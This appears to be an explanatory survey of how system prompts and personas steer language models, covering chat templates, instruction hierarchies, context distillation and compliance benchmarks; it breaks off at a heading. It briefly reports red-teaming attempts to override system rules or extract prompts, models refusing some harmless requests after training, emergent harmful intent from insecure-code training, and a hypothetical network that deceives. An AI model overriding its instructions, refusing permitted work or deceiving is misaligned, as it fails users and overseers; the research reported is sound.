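# Choosing a language model's persona or system prompt for each question

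## What system prompts and personas are, and who can choose them

A system prompt is text placed before the user's message in a conversation with a large language model to set how the model should behave. It may set the tone, rule out certain subjects, supply today's date or specify a format. Very often it also gives the model a persona, as in "you are an experienced tax adviser". The developer of a product usually writes the system prompt once and uses it for every question from every customer. But a program can also pick a different prompt for each question, a language model can write one on the spot, or training can build a prompt's effect into the model so that no prompt is necessary. Researchers have only fairly recently begun to study whether any of these methods gives better answers than one good fixed prompt.

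### How a chat reaches the model

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. It assigns probabilities to the next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that chat models work the same way. The chat program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, and a template turns the list into one sequence. The usual roles are system (instructions on how to act), user (the person's messages) and assistant (the model's replies). Special control tokens mark where each message begins.

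In the documentation's example, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The flattened sequence contains, in order, a marker for the system turn, the system message, a marker for the user turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the sequence by explaining, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are not food. Without the final marker, it may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

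These markers are conventions that differ between models. Two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either model performs much worse with the wrong ones. Some models, such as Google's Gemma-3-27B, have no system slot, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) put Gemma's persona text at the top of the user's message. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models add a developer role to the usual three, according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*.

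Text placed early changes what comes later because every prediction depends on everything before it. Write s for the system prompt, x for the user's question and y for the answer, which consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ. With the vertical bar read as "given", the probability of the whole answer is

p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) · p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | s, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt s appears in every factor. It shifts the odds of the first word, and of each later word both directly and through the words already written. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, give the example of a model that puts very high probability on 64 after the numbers 1 to 63. A pirate sentence in the prompt makes "matey" more likely in the same way. Behaviour that depends on the prompt like this is called prompt-conditioned, and it ends when the prompt is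 removed because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training.

### Why the model obeys, and whom

A model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict enormous amounts of text, has not learned to treat a system prompt as binding. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *RLHF Book*, such a model is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and might continue with more quiz questions. Instruction tuning continues the training on conversations in chat format. It usually counts errors only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write replies that fit the preceding system and user text. Developers then train the model to give the system prompt priority over conflicting user requests. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a second model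 rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and the model in training is rewarded for following the system prompt while still helping with whatever does not conflict. *HIPO* (2026) treats compliance with the system prompt as a constraint and maximises usefulness to the user within it. With both methods, the priority is a learned tendency, and models sometimes fail to follow it.

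Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe three layers of text that takes priority, each written by a different party. The company that provides the model sets baseline rules that nobody else can override. The developer of an application adds instructions for its own use case. Users can often save lasting preferences, for instance on style, but these rank lowest. None of the three sees everything the others have written, and most providers keep their own system prompts confidential. A developer can let a program choose the persona, and a user can ask for one, but only within the limits set by the layers above. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh also reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can do.

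### Five arrangements for one tax question

Suppose someone types this message, x, into a bookkeeping app: "I moved abroad in March and I still rent out my old flat. Where do I pay tax on the rent?"

With no system prompt, the model draws its answer from p(y | x). It still answers in the manner of a helpful assistant, because training has made that its default. Experiments normally use this condition as the baseline.

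With a fixed system prompt, the model draws its answer y from p(y | s, x), where x is the question and the system prompt s is the same for every x. For example, the developer may have written "You are a careful tax adviser for small businesses. Keep answers short." This prompt suits most of the questions the app gets, but it is less suited to one from a private landlord who has moved abroad. It also stays in place when the same landlord next asks for a polite reminder to send to a tenant whose rent is late.

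Per-question selection starts from a list of prompts, such as an international tax lawyer, a bookkeeper, a patient explainer and an empty prompt. A function g picks one entry for each question, so s = g(x) and the answer comes from p(y | g(x), x). For the rent question, g would presumably return the tax lawyer. The function may be a keyword rule, a small classifier or another language model. When the list contains only a persona and an empty prompt, g simply switches the persona on or off.

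A prompt-writing model needs no list. It reads the question and composes a prompt, perhaps "You advise people who change country partway through a tax year. Find out which two countries are involved before you say where tax is due." The answering model then replies under that prompt. If q(s | x) is the probability that the writer produces s, the answer distribution of the whole system is

Σₛ q(s | x) · p(y | s, x)

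where the sum runs over every prompt that the writer might produce, though in use the system draws just one. Writer and answerer can be separate models, which lets a small cheap model steer a large one. They can also be the same model, which then writes itself a briefing before it answers. That comes close to ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and a fair test has to allow for the extra computation.

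Context distillation removes the prompt and changes the weights. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the new ones, training aims at

p_θ′(y | x) ≈ p_θ(y | s, x)

so that the model, given only the rent question, answers as it used to answer with the adviser prompt in front.

### How context distillation works

Askell and colleagues introduced the technique because a prompt takes up room in the model's limited context window and costs computation each time. Training on the text of the prompt itself would not do the job. A model trained on the list from 1 to 63 comes to expect lists of that kind, but it does not expect the next thing it sees to be 64. They instead ran the original model with the prompt C and trained a copy without it to give the same probabilities, by minimising

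L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, X is text from a large corpus, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. The researchers' prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On many but not all of their evaluations, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. Human raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the researchers took as weak evidence of a small loss from distillation.

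*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the idea to task instructions and reasoning. The model first sees the instructions and works through a problem on a scratch-pad. It then learns to give its own final answer from the problem alone. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a student model on answers it writes itself without the prompt. A teacher model that has the prompt scores each token of the answer, and the student shifts towards tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. On medical multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% with no prompt, 72.2% with a prompt tuned for the subject and 76.7% after distillation. The distilled model had also practised on questions from the same dataset, so the comparison does not isolate what the prompt contributed.

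The two sides of the approximation match only when the distilled model is given the question alone. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled fixed prompts and hints into models, then put the same text back in front of the question. In 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell and the restored text turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Ordinary distillation trains p_θ′(y | x) but does not constrain p_θ′(y | s, x). A developer who distils the adviser prompt but forgets to delete it may end up with a worse app.

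Distilling one fixed prompt into a model reproduces the behaviour of that prompt but involves no choice. The training data can instead pair each question with its own prompt, with p_θ(y | g(x), x) as the target. The weights then have to learn g as well. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) aims for a similar result with a different method. It uses a human reply to each situation as the reference for which advising approach fits. In two of its training recipes, the model learns to imitate the reply whose approach is closest to that reference, or to prefer that reply to one further from it. The trained models receive the situation without a persona prompt.

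A persona trained into a model's weights is also harder to remove than one set by a prompt. Lambert's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, reports tests in which researchers told models to break character. The models easily dropped personas set by a system prompt but kept showing those they had been trained to have.

### Personas and task instructions

A persona, such as "You are a tax adviser", gives the model a role from which it must infer how to behave. An instruction, such as "Name the rules of both countries, state your assumptions and give the filing deadline", specifies the behaviour directly and would work as well with an unrelated persona.

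Real prompts mix character description with instructions. One of the persona cards in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), labelled "Concise", reads in part "You keep it short and plain", which is phrased as a description of character but is an instruction about length. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about the difference. It divides a persona into Who (identity, aims and scope of responsibility), How (rules of behaviour and the conditions under which each applies) and What (complete worked examples). Its test case, an "Accountable-Professional", has to ask a targeted question when essential information is missing and answer directly when it is not. In the landlord example, such a professional would ask which countries are involved, but so would a model given only that rule and no professional identity.

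If "You are a meticulous tax adviser who works step by step and checks every sum" produces better answers than an empty prompt, the improvement could come from the tax adviser persona, from the instructions to work step by step and check sums, or only from the two together. Telling these explanations apart requires testing four conditions: no prompt, the persona alone, the instructions alone, and both.

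### One prompt per question or one per task

A second confusion is between choosing a system prompt once for a domain and choosing one for each question. Ye and colleagues' medical prompt came from MetaSPO, which searches for a good system prompt for a whole domain. Wang and colleagues also used MetaSPO, running the search separately for each base model. Such a search can produce a far better prompt than a developer's first draft, but every medical question then gets the same prompt, so it is still a fixed system prompt.

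Papers may call such prompts optimised or adaptive. A method chooses per question if it can give different prompts to two questions from the same benchmark. In the bookkeeping app, a search over a thousand past tax questions would yield the best single adviser prompt for all of them. Choosing per question can improve on that prompt only where the landlord and the shopkeeper are better served by different prompts, and the size of the improvement has to be worked out separately.

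### The persona selection model

The notation p(y | s, x) shows that a prompt shifts the answer, but it does not explain why a few words about identity change so much else, such as tone, caution and what the model brings up unasked. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation, which the three credit largely to earlier writers. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

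Their account begins with pre-training. Predicting what people write requires some model of the people, so a language model learns to simulate a great range of characters, real and fictional, and these are its personas. Later training concentrates on one character, the Assistant. Each training example, an input with a desired reply, works as evidence about what the Assistant is like: hypotheses that predicted the reply gain weight and the others lose it. At the end there is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the text of a particular conversation narrows it further. With z for a version of the Assistant,

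p(y | s, x) = Σ_z p(z | s, x) · p(y | z, x)

Zhang and colleagues write this with an integral instead of a sum, and call the first factor persona selection and the second persona realization. On this view, the adviser prompt works by making the versions that ask about residence and tax treaties more likely. The formula assumes that the prompt affects the answer only through z. That is plausible for "you are a tax adviser", but less plausible for a prompt that states this year's tax-free allowance, because such a prompt supplies a fact and hardly changes the character.

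Some of the better evidence comes from training models to write insecure code. Models trained to do this in reply to ordinary requests can then express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This does not happen when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but writing insecure code suggests a malicious character when no one asked for it and an obedient one when someone did. There is also evidence from models' internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in several models' activity that tracks how far a model is in its default Assistant mode. Pushing activity away from that mode made the models more inclined to identify as something else.

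Marks and colleagues attribute many of a model's odd mistakes to the limits of the underlying network, which may simulate a knowledgeable character badly. If so, a prompt for an expert persona can select the version of the Assistant that makes the most use of what the network has learned about tax, but it cannot supply tax law the network never learned.

The three researchers are confident that personas explain a good deal of a model's behaviour but unsure whether they explain all of it. At one end of the range of views they describe, the network is a neutral engine and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it simulates. At the other end, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. A middle position, which they call the router view, is that training produces a simple mechanism that picks the persona to enact. They imagine a network with two characters, Alice,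 whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it were trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the network might learn to switch to Bob when the subject comes up. The system as a whole would then deceive, even though neither character would be lying. The researchers do not think present evidence settles which view is right. They also leave open whether their account will last, since it rests on habits from pre-training and the later phases of training keep growing. Those phases grew rapidly in 2025, but the researchers had not noticed the account becoming a worse guide through that year.

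## Tests of how well models follow a fixed system prompt

Choosing a persona for each question helps only if the model follows it, so the weaknesses that models show with a fixed system prompt also matter when a program picks a new one for each question. Researchers have tested models with user messages that contradict the system prompt, with system prompts that contain many rules, and with long conversations. Newer models are much better than those of 2024 at following the system prompt when the user contradicts it. They still break at least one rule almost every time a prompt contains eighty, and most follow the prompt somewhat less closely as a conversation goes on.

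### The instruction hierarchy

Early chat models often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from a user or a web page. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models should rank the system message first, the user's message second and the output of tools such as web search last. Models should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot whose system prompt makes it a car salesman should switch to Spanish if the user asks, but it should ignore or refuse a user's instruction to become a gardening helper.

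The OpenAI team built training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread these over the different message types. The model learned to reply as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

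OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the resulting rule exactly. Start with the set of all possible replies and go down the ranking one role at a time. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

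Suppose the tax app's system prompt limits answers to under 100 words. If a user asks for French, the model should give a short answer in French, because a reply can follow both instructions. If a user asks for 2,000 words, the model should still answer in under 100.

This definition suits instructions with a clear pass or fail. It is harder to apply to "you are a careful tax adviser", since nobody can list the replies that a careful adviser would give. Most tests therefore measure obedience to checkable rules rather than faithfulness to a character. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) count "only respond in English" as a guardrail but exclude an instruction to be humorous. They discarded simple role-playing prompts without guardrails, but some of the prompts they kept combine a role with a guardrail. One casts the model as Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's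 harbour who may reply only with quacks and descriptions of what he does, and a conflicting user message tells him to speak English.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

In early 2025, models often failed to follow the system prompt even when it conflicted with the user's message over a simple formatting rule. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". It tested each pair both ways, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, which made 1,200 cases. When given a single rule, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the share of replies that satisfied only the system rule ranged from 9.6% for a Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The remaining replies included some that satisfied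 neither rule. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's share from 47.0% to 63.8% on the plainly worded cases.

Mu and colleagues built more realistic tests from 14 system prompts, which they adapted from assistants that people had published on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They wrote 239 user messages by hand that either fit the prompt or conflict with it. In a further 504 cases, they tried to distract the model with worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Guo and colleagues later ran the same tests on GPT-5-Mini, which allows a rough comparison of models across about a year. On the handwritten cases, GPT-4o mini passed 64%, the reasoning model o3-mini 83% and GPT-5-Mini 82%. On the distractors, the three scored 48%, 82% and 88%. Most of the improvement came with o3-mini, which works through a problem before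 it answers. But reasoning was not enough by itself, since DeepSeek's R1 also reasons and passed only 47% of the handwritten cases.

Guo and colleagues then gave GPT-5-Mini further training on conflicts. A second model repeatedly wrote user messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a system rule, and a short program checked whether each reply still obeyed the rule. GPT-5-Mini's scores rose to 89% on the handwritten cases and 95% on the distractors. Its robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

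A broader test confirms that the best models now follow the system prompt in most cases where a user directly contradicts it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations five times each on 499 cases in which a user's request conflicted with a system rule. Mean compliance was 84.6%, compared with 96.6% on control cases without a conflict. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, but Qwen 3 235B scored only 60.4%.

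The type of rule also mattered. Models stayed within permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Developers can improve compliance by wording a rule more firmly. On 99 cases that McCauley and colleagues wrote at several levels of strictness, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Extra clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2%. The score fell to 85.0% when the system prompt also dictated the exact refusal, but replies then had to use that refusal as well as obey the rule, so the drop does not mean that models broke the original rule more often. These results suggest that a model that writes prompts needs to consider the wording of a rule as well as its content, because a plainly stated rule may not be followed when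 a user disagrees with it.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, report much lower obedience. They tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios with conflicting one-line instructions. In one scenario, the system message asks for field names in one capitalization style and a later message asks for another. When the system instruction came first, Qwen 3 models followed it over the later one in only 6% to 17% of cases, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The rates were 63% and 76% for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were trained to follow the hierarchy. These figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction. When all usable replies are counted, the smaller gpt-oss model's rate falls to 35%.

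The two tests' results are less contradictory than they appear. Qwen models do badly in both, and the models that score highest in McCauley and colleagues' test are mostly ones that Laddha and colleagues could not download. The instructions also differ, since McCauley and colleagues mostly test restrictions that the user tries to get round, whereas a request for a different naming style looks like an ordinary change of mind. A persona could resemble either kind of instruction. "Never give legal advice" works as a restriction, but "speak like a patient teacher" is a preference that a model may readily drop when the user's next message has a different tone.

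A system prompt differs from a user's message in its position, the special slot it occupies and its wording, which often reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues tested these features separately by moving the same text around. Qwen 3 mainly followed whatever came last. When the conflicting lines came from users, tools or saved notes, not the system prompt, the later one was followed 69% to 89% of the time. Moving the system line after the conflicting one increased compliance with it by 20 to 48 percentage points. Within a single message, however, every model favored the first of two conflicting lines.

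In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an opening policy less often when it was in the system slot than when the same labelled text was in a user message. This held for all 14 models, with and without step-by-step reasoning where a model offered both, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. This may be because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system slot, next to the policy. The system slot had no such disadvantage in formatting tasks, which didn't include these tools.

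Which instruction prevails also depends on the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and sorted them into three groups: those that favour the system prompt, those that favour the user, and those for which it makes no difference where the instruction appears. Users will rarely learn which instruction the model didn't follow. By Laddha and colleagues' keyword count, no model mentioned or hedged the conflict in more than 3% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions.

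### Many rules at once

Models can also fail to follow a system prompt when nobody contradicts it. Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty rules of the form "if this happens, say that" to a prompt for a choose-your-own-adventure game, then sent messages that triggered the rules. All five models they tested followed a few rules reasonably well, but their performance approached zero as the number of rules grew. o3-mini's performance declined more slowly than the others'.

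Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, repeated the exercise with newer models and up to 160 rules. Each model had to write short essays that followed rules about length, the first word, the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs, and many words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule, out of 160 essays for each combination of model and number of rules.

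| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, since each extra rule is another chance to fail. If a model obeys each rule with probability q, independently of the others, it obeys all N rules with probability qᴺ. Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules implies a q of about 0.994. At that rate it would write a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80, but its actual scores were 24% and 0%. So the rules must interfere with each other, perhaps because the model loses track of some or because so many required words do not fit easily into a short essay. The measure is also strict, since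 an essay that breaks one of 80 rules counts as a complete failure.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that nearly all models' compliance dropped distinctly once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Order also mattered, and Claude and Gemini models tended to comply better with later constraints. In Eliav's test, moving all the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, the move raised the share obeyed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash.

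Published assistants usually have far fewer rules than this. Mu and colleagues counted an average of 5.1 guardrails in the prompts they collected, though some had many more. These results suggest that choosing a prompt for each question could help, because the chosen prompt could leave out rules that do not apply, while a fixed prompt has to contain the rules for every kind of question the app might get. The tests vary the number of rules but do not select the relevant ones, so they do not measure how much this would help.

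### Long conversations

A system prompt stays at the start of the conversation while the text after it keeps growing. Researchers call it persona drift when a model moves away from the character that a prompt or its training gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

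Newer models still follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (2026) measured how well models kept to users' constraints over 50 turns. Accuracy fell even when models had to follow only one constraint, given in the first turn. When constraints changed at random points, average performance dropped by 27% between the first turn and the last. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also declined considerably.

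*IHBench* (2026) tested voice agents that have to follow a set workflow. Of 26 configurations, 24 became less likely to complete their task as the conversation got longer. The exceptions were GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2. In a logistic regression, the average slope was −0.030 per turn, which means that over twenty turns the odds of success fall to e^(−0.6), or about 55% of what they were. Open-weight models declined about three times as steeply as closed ones.

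Drift also depends on the topic of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* measured how far a model's internal activity moved from its default Assistant mode in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI system playing the user. The activity moved only slightly in conversations about coding or writing, but much further when the simulated user was working through emotional problems or asking philosophical questions about AI. The model had no system prompt, so these results show drift in its trained character rather than in a prompted persona.

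### Why models stop following the prompt

One explanation for drift is that attention to the system prompt fades. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text and competes with more tokens for attention. Li and colleagues proposed this as a cause of the drift they saw, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists several later studies that also found instructions having less effect as turns accumulate. These findings are consistent with fading attention, but also with other explanations.

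More direct tests give this explanation less support. Mu and colleagues tried several versions of Li and colleagues' technique for increasing attention to the system prompt while the model writes, and saw little improvement. Their distractor cases also suggest that distance is not the only cause. Each added example of an unrelated task made the cases harder when the examples were presented as a series of user messages and model replies, but not when they were all in one user message. The system prompt is about equally far away in both arrangements, but the series of messages contains a record of the model apparently doing something else, which it then continues.

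Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated length from content in another way. They copied a real coding session of thousands of steps at 12 points and added a personal question to each copy, such as one about the model's favourite programming language. They asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual cautious assistant. For 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 points more than the filler did. In the session they examined most closely, the gap was present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. After the real session, a typical model that would normally disclaim any preference chose Python. Length alone cannot explain the gap, since the filler was just as long. Attention may still be involved, because all earlier text affects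 the answer through it, but the content of that text seems to matter more than its quantity.

Another explanation is that models are trained on too few examples of a system prompt and a user in conflict. This one has better support, because scores rose when researchers added such examples. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 real system prompts and had a model write about ten user messages for each, half of them in conflict with the prompt. They first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate good replies from a broad mix of data that included these messages. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer a good reply over a bad reply to the same message. On the handwritten cases, the model scored 39% when trained on ordinary chat data, 46% after the first step and 65% after the second. On the distractors, the scores were 21%, 25% and 67%. Most of the gain therefore came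 from adding examples of bad replies.

The kind of conflict in the training data matters too. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that two large training sets, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, contained no cases in which the system prompt and the user each set a task to perform on the other's text. In the paper's own examples, the system prompt might say to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user says to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. Training on 9,544 such cases improved results on four benchmarks with conflicts not seen in training.

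Some models seem to register the system prompt without giving it enough weight. Mu and colleagues tested this with classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. For each possible next token y, with s for the system prompt and x for the rest of the conversation, the model's score becomes

log p(y | x) + γ · [log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)]

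With γ = 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt in place. Larger values push the answer further in the direction the prompt was already moving it. At its best setting, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 47% to 58% on the handwritten cases and from 62% to 79% on the distractors. It added very little after Mu and colleagues' training, which suggests that the training had already strengthened the same tendency.

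Evidence from a model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. *How Language Models Choose Sides* examined Llama-3.1-8B, which usually follows the user when the user and the system prompt conflict, and found that its internal activity can be used to predict which instruction it will follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The study covered one model and four kinds of conflict, so it is too early to say that other models work the same way.

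### Searching for a better fixed prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and search for a better system prompt. MetaSPO, the method used to find the medical prompt in Ye and colleagues' distillation experiment, automates this search. Choi, Baek and Hwang (*System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, 2025) designed it to find one system prompt that suits many tasks. Each task also has its own user prompt, a short instruction such as "classify this review" that comes before the individual question.

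The difficulty is that the best system prompt depends on the user prompts, and the best user prompts depend on the system prompt. Write s for the system prompt, uᵢ for the user prompt of task i, and score(s, uᵢ) for the average result on that task. MetaSPO looks for

s* = the s that maximises the average over tasks of score(s, uᵢ*)

where uᵢ* = the u that maximises score(s, u) on task i.

The method alternates between two loops. The inner loop keeps the system prompt fixed and works on one task at a time. It runs the current user prompt, collects the wrong answers, and has a language model identify what went wrong and write several revised user prompts. It then keeps those that score best. The outer loop revises the system prompt in the same way, but it pools the wrong answers from all the tasks, tests each candidate with many user prompts, and keeps only candidates that do well across all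 of them.

Choi and colleagues tested the result on 14 tasks not used in the search, each with ten different user prompts. A default system prompt scored 32.2 on average. An instruction to reason step by step scored 33.2, and SPRIG, an earlier method for optimising system prompts, scored 35.0. MetaSPO's single prompt for all domains scored 41.4.

Results varied widely between tasks. Nearly two thirds of the total gain over the default came from three tasks that involved analysing product reviews, where scores rose by 24 to 32 points. On two tasks that require answers based on supplied documents, the new prompt lowered scores from 15.1 to 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7. When Choi and colleagues instead searched for a separate prompt for each of the five domains, scores on both document tasks beat the default and the overall average reached 44.5.

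Using five prompts instead of one added 3.1 points, an early sign that different questions benefit from different system prompts. But most of the improvement over the default, 9.2 points out of 12.3, came from finding a better fixed prompt. If an experiment compares per-question selection only with a default prompt, researchers could easily attribute to selection gains that a good fixed prompt would have produced.

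### Prompted traits and trained-in traits

Character training gives a model its traits through further training instead of a system prompt. These traits appear to hold better under direct pressure, as in the break-character tests from Lambert's lecture. According to Neumann and colleagues' review, several studies also found that models followed pre-defined values such as helpfulness more reliably than values a user specified.

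Unwanted traits are similarly persistent. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for odd behaviours that models had picked up from their training data, then repeated the search using the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describe the intended behaviour in detail. The prompts made the odd behaviours much rarer but did not eliminate them. A developer who chooses a persona by prompt is therefore adding to the character a model already has, and parts of that character may still affect its answers.

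However, trained traits can also fade. The cautious assistant that faded in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions was a trained character, as was the one that drifted in the conversations about therapy and philosophy. Neither experiment tested a prompted version of the same character in the same conversation, so it is unclear whether the trained or the prompted version would have faded sooner. Ding and colleagues restored the usual manner of nearly all the models they measured by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and gave an example of the right kind of reply. Exchanges without the reminder also had some effect, which suggests that the interruption itself helps reset the model's tone.

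The main drawback of training a trait into a model is the loss of flexibility. A developer can change a prompt between questions, but changing the weights takes another round of training. A model trained to give careful, formal tax advice may write a friendly note for a tenant in the same manner, and the stability that protects the habit from hostile users also makes it harder for the developer to switch off. Training can also leave the model sensitive to its old prompt in unhelpful ways, as in Wang and colleagues' distillation experiments.

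Instruction-hierarchy training avoids part of this trade-off because it strengthens the model's tendency to follow any system prompt it receives, without committing it to one persona. It is the more useful kind of training for a system that changes its prompt with every question, if the developer can accept some loss in ordinary conversation like the one Guo and colleagues measured.

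## Benchmark tests of whether persona prompts change accuracy

A model can follow a persona faithfully without answering more accurately. Benchmarks with known right answers, such as exam questions and maths problems, can measure accuracy without anyone judging which of two answers reads better. Early experiments reported large gains from telling a model that it was an expert. Later experiments, with more models and better controls, found that an expert persona usually changes accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points, but an unsuitable persona can lower it by ten or more.

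### Early reports of large gains

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5 a role suited to each task, such as an excellent maths teacher. They sampled several in-character replies from the model, chose the most immersive one, and put the role prompt and that reply before every question in the task. Accuracy was higher with the role than with the question alone on 10 of 12 benchmarks. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on five of them.

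| Task | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Following coin flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

The last three tasks account for most of the improvement. The role raised accuracy on them by an average of 41 points, compared with about 3 points on the other nine benchmarks. They were also the only tasks on which GPT-3.5 did not reason step by step by default. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised accuracy on all three, and on two of them it raised accuracy more than the role did.

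Some of the roles also contained instructions. For the swapped objects, the model played a recorder who "will fully record the whole process", which amounts to telling it to write down every step. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that instruction from that of the recorder role itself. But step-by-step reasoning does not explain all of the benefit of roles, since the role kept a lead of about ten points on the algebra problems.

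Kong and colleagues compared prompts with and without a role, but much of the other early evidence lacked that comparison. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen of the papers tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the version, and several did not test the model without a persona. Results also conflicted. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) cites work by Han and Wang in which adding a role before maths questions did not always help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

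### A survey of 162 roles

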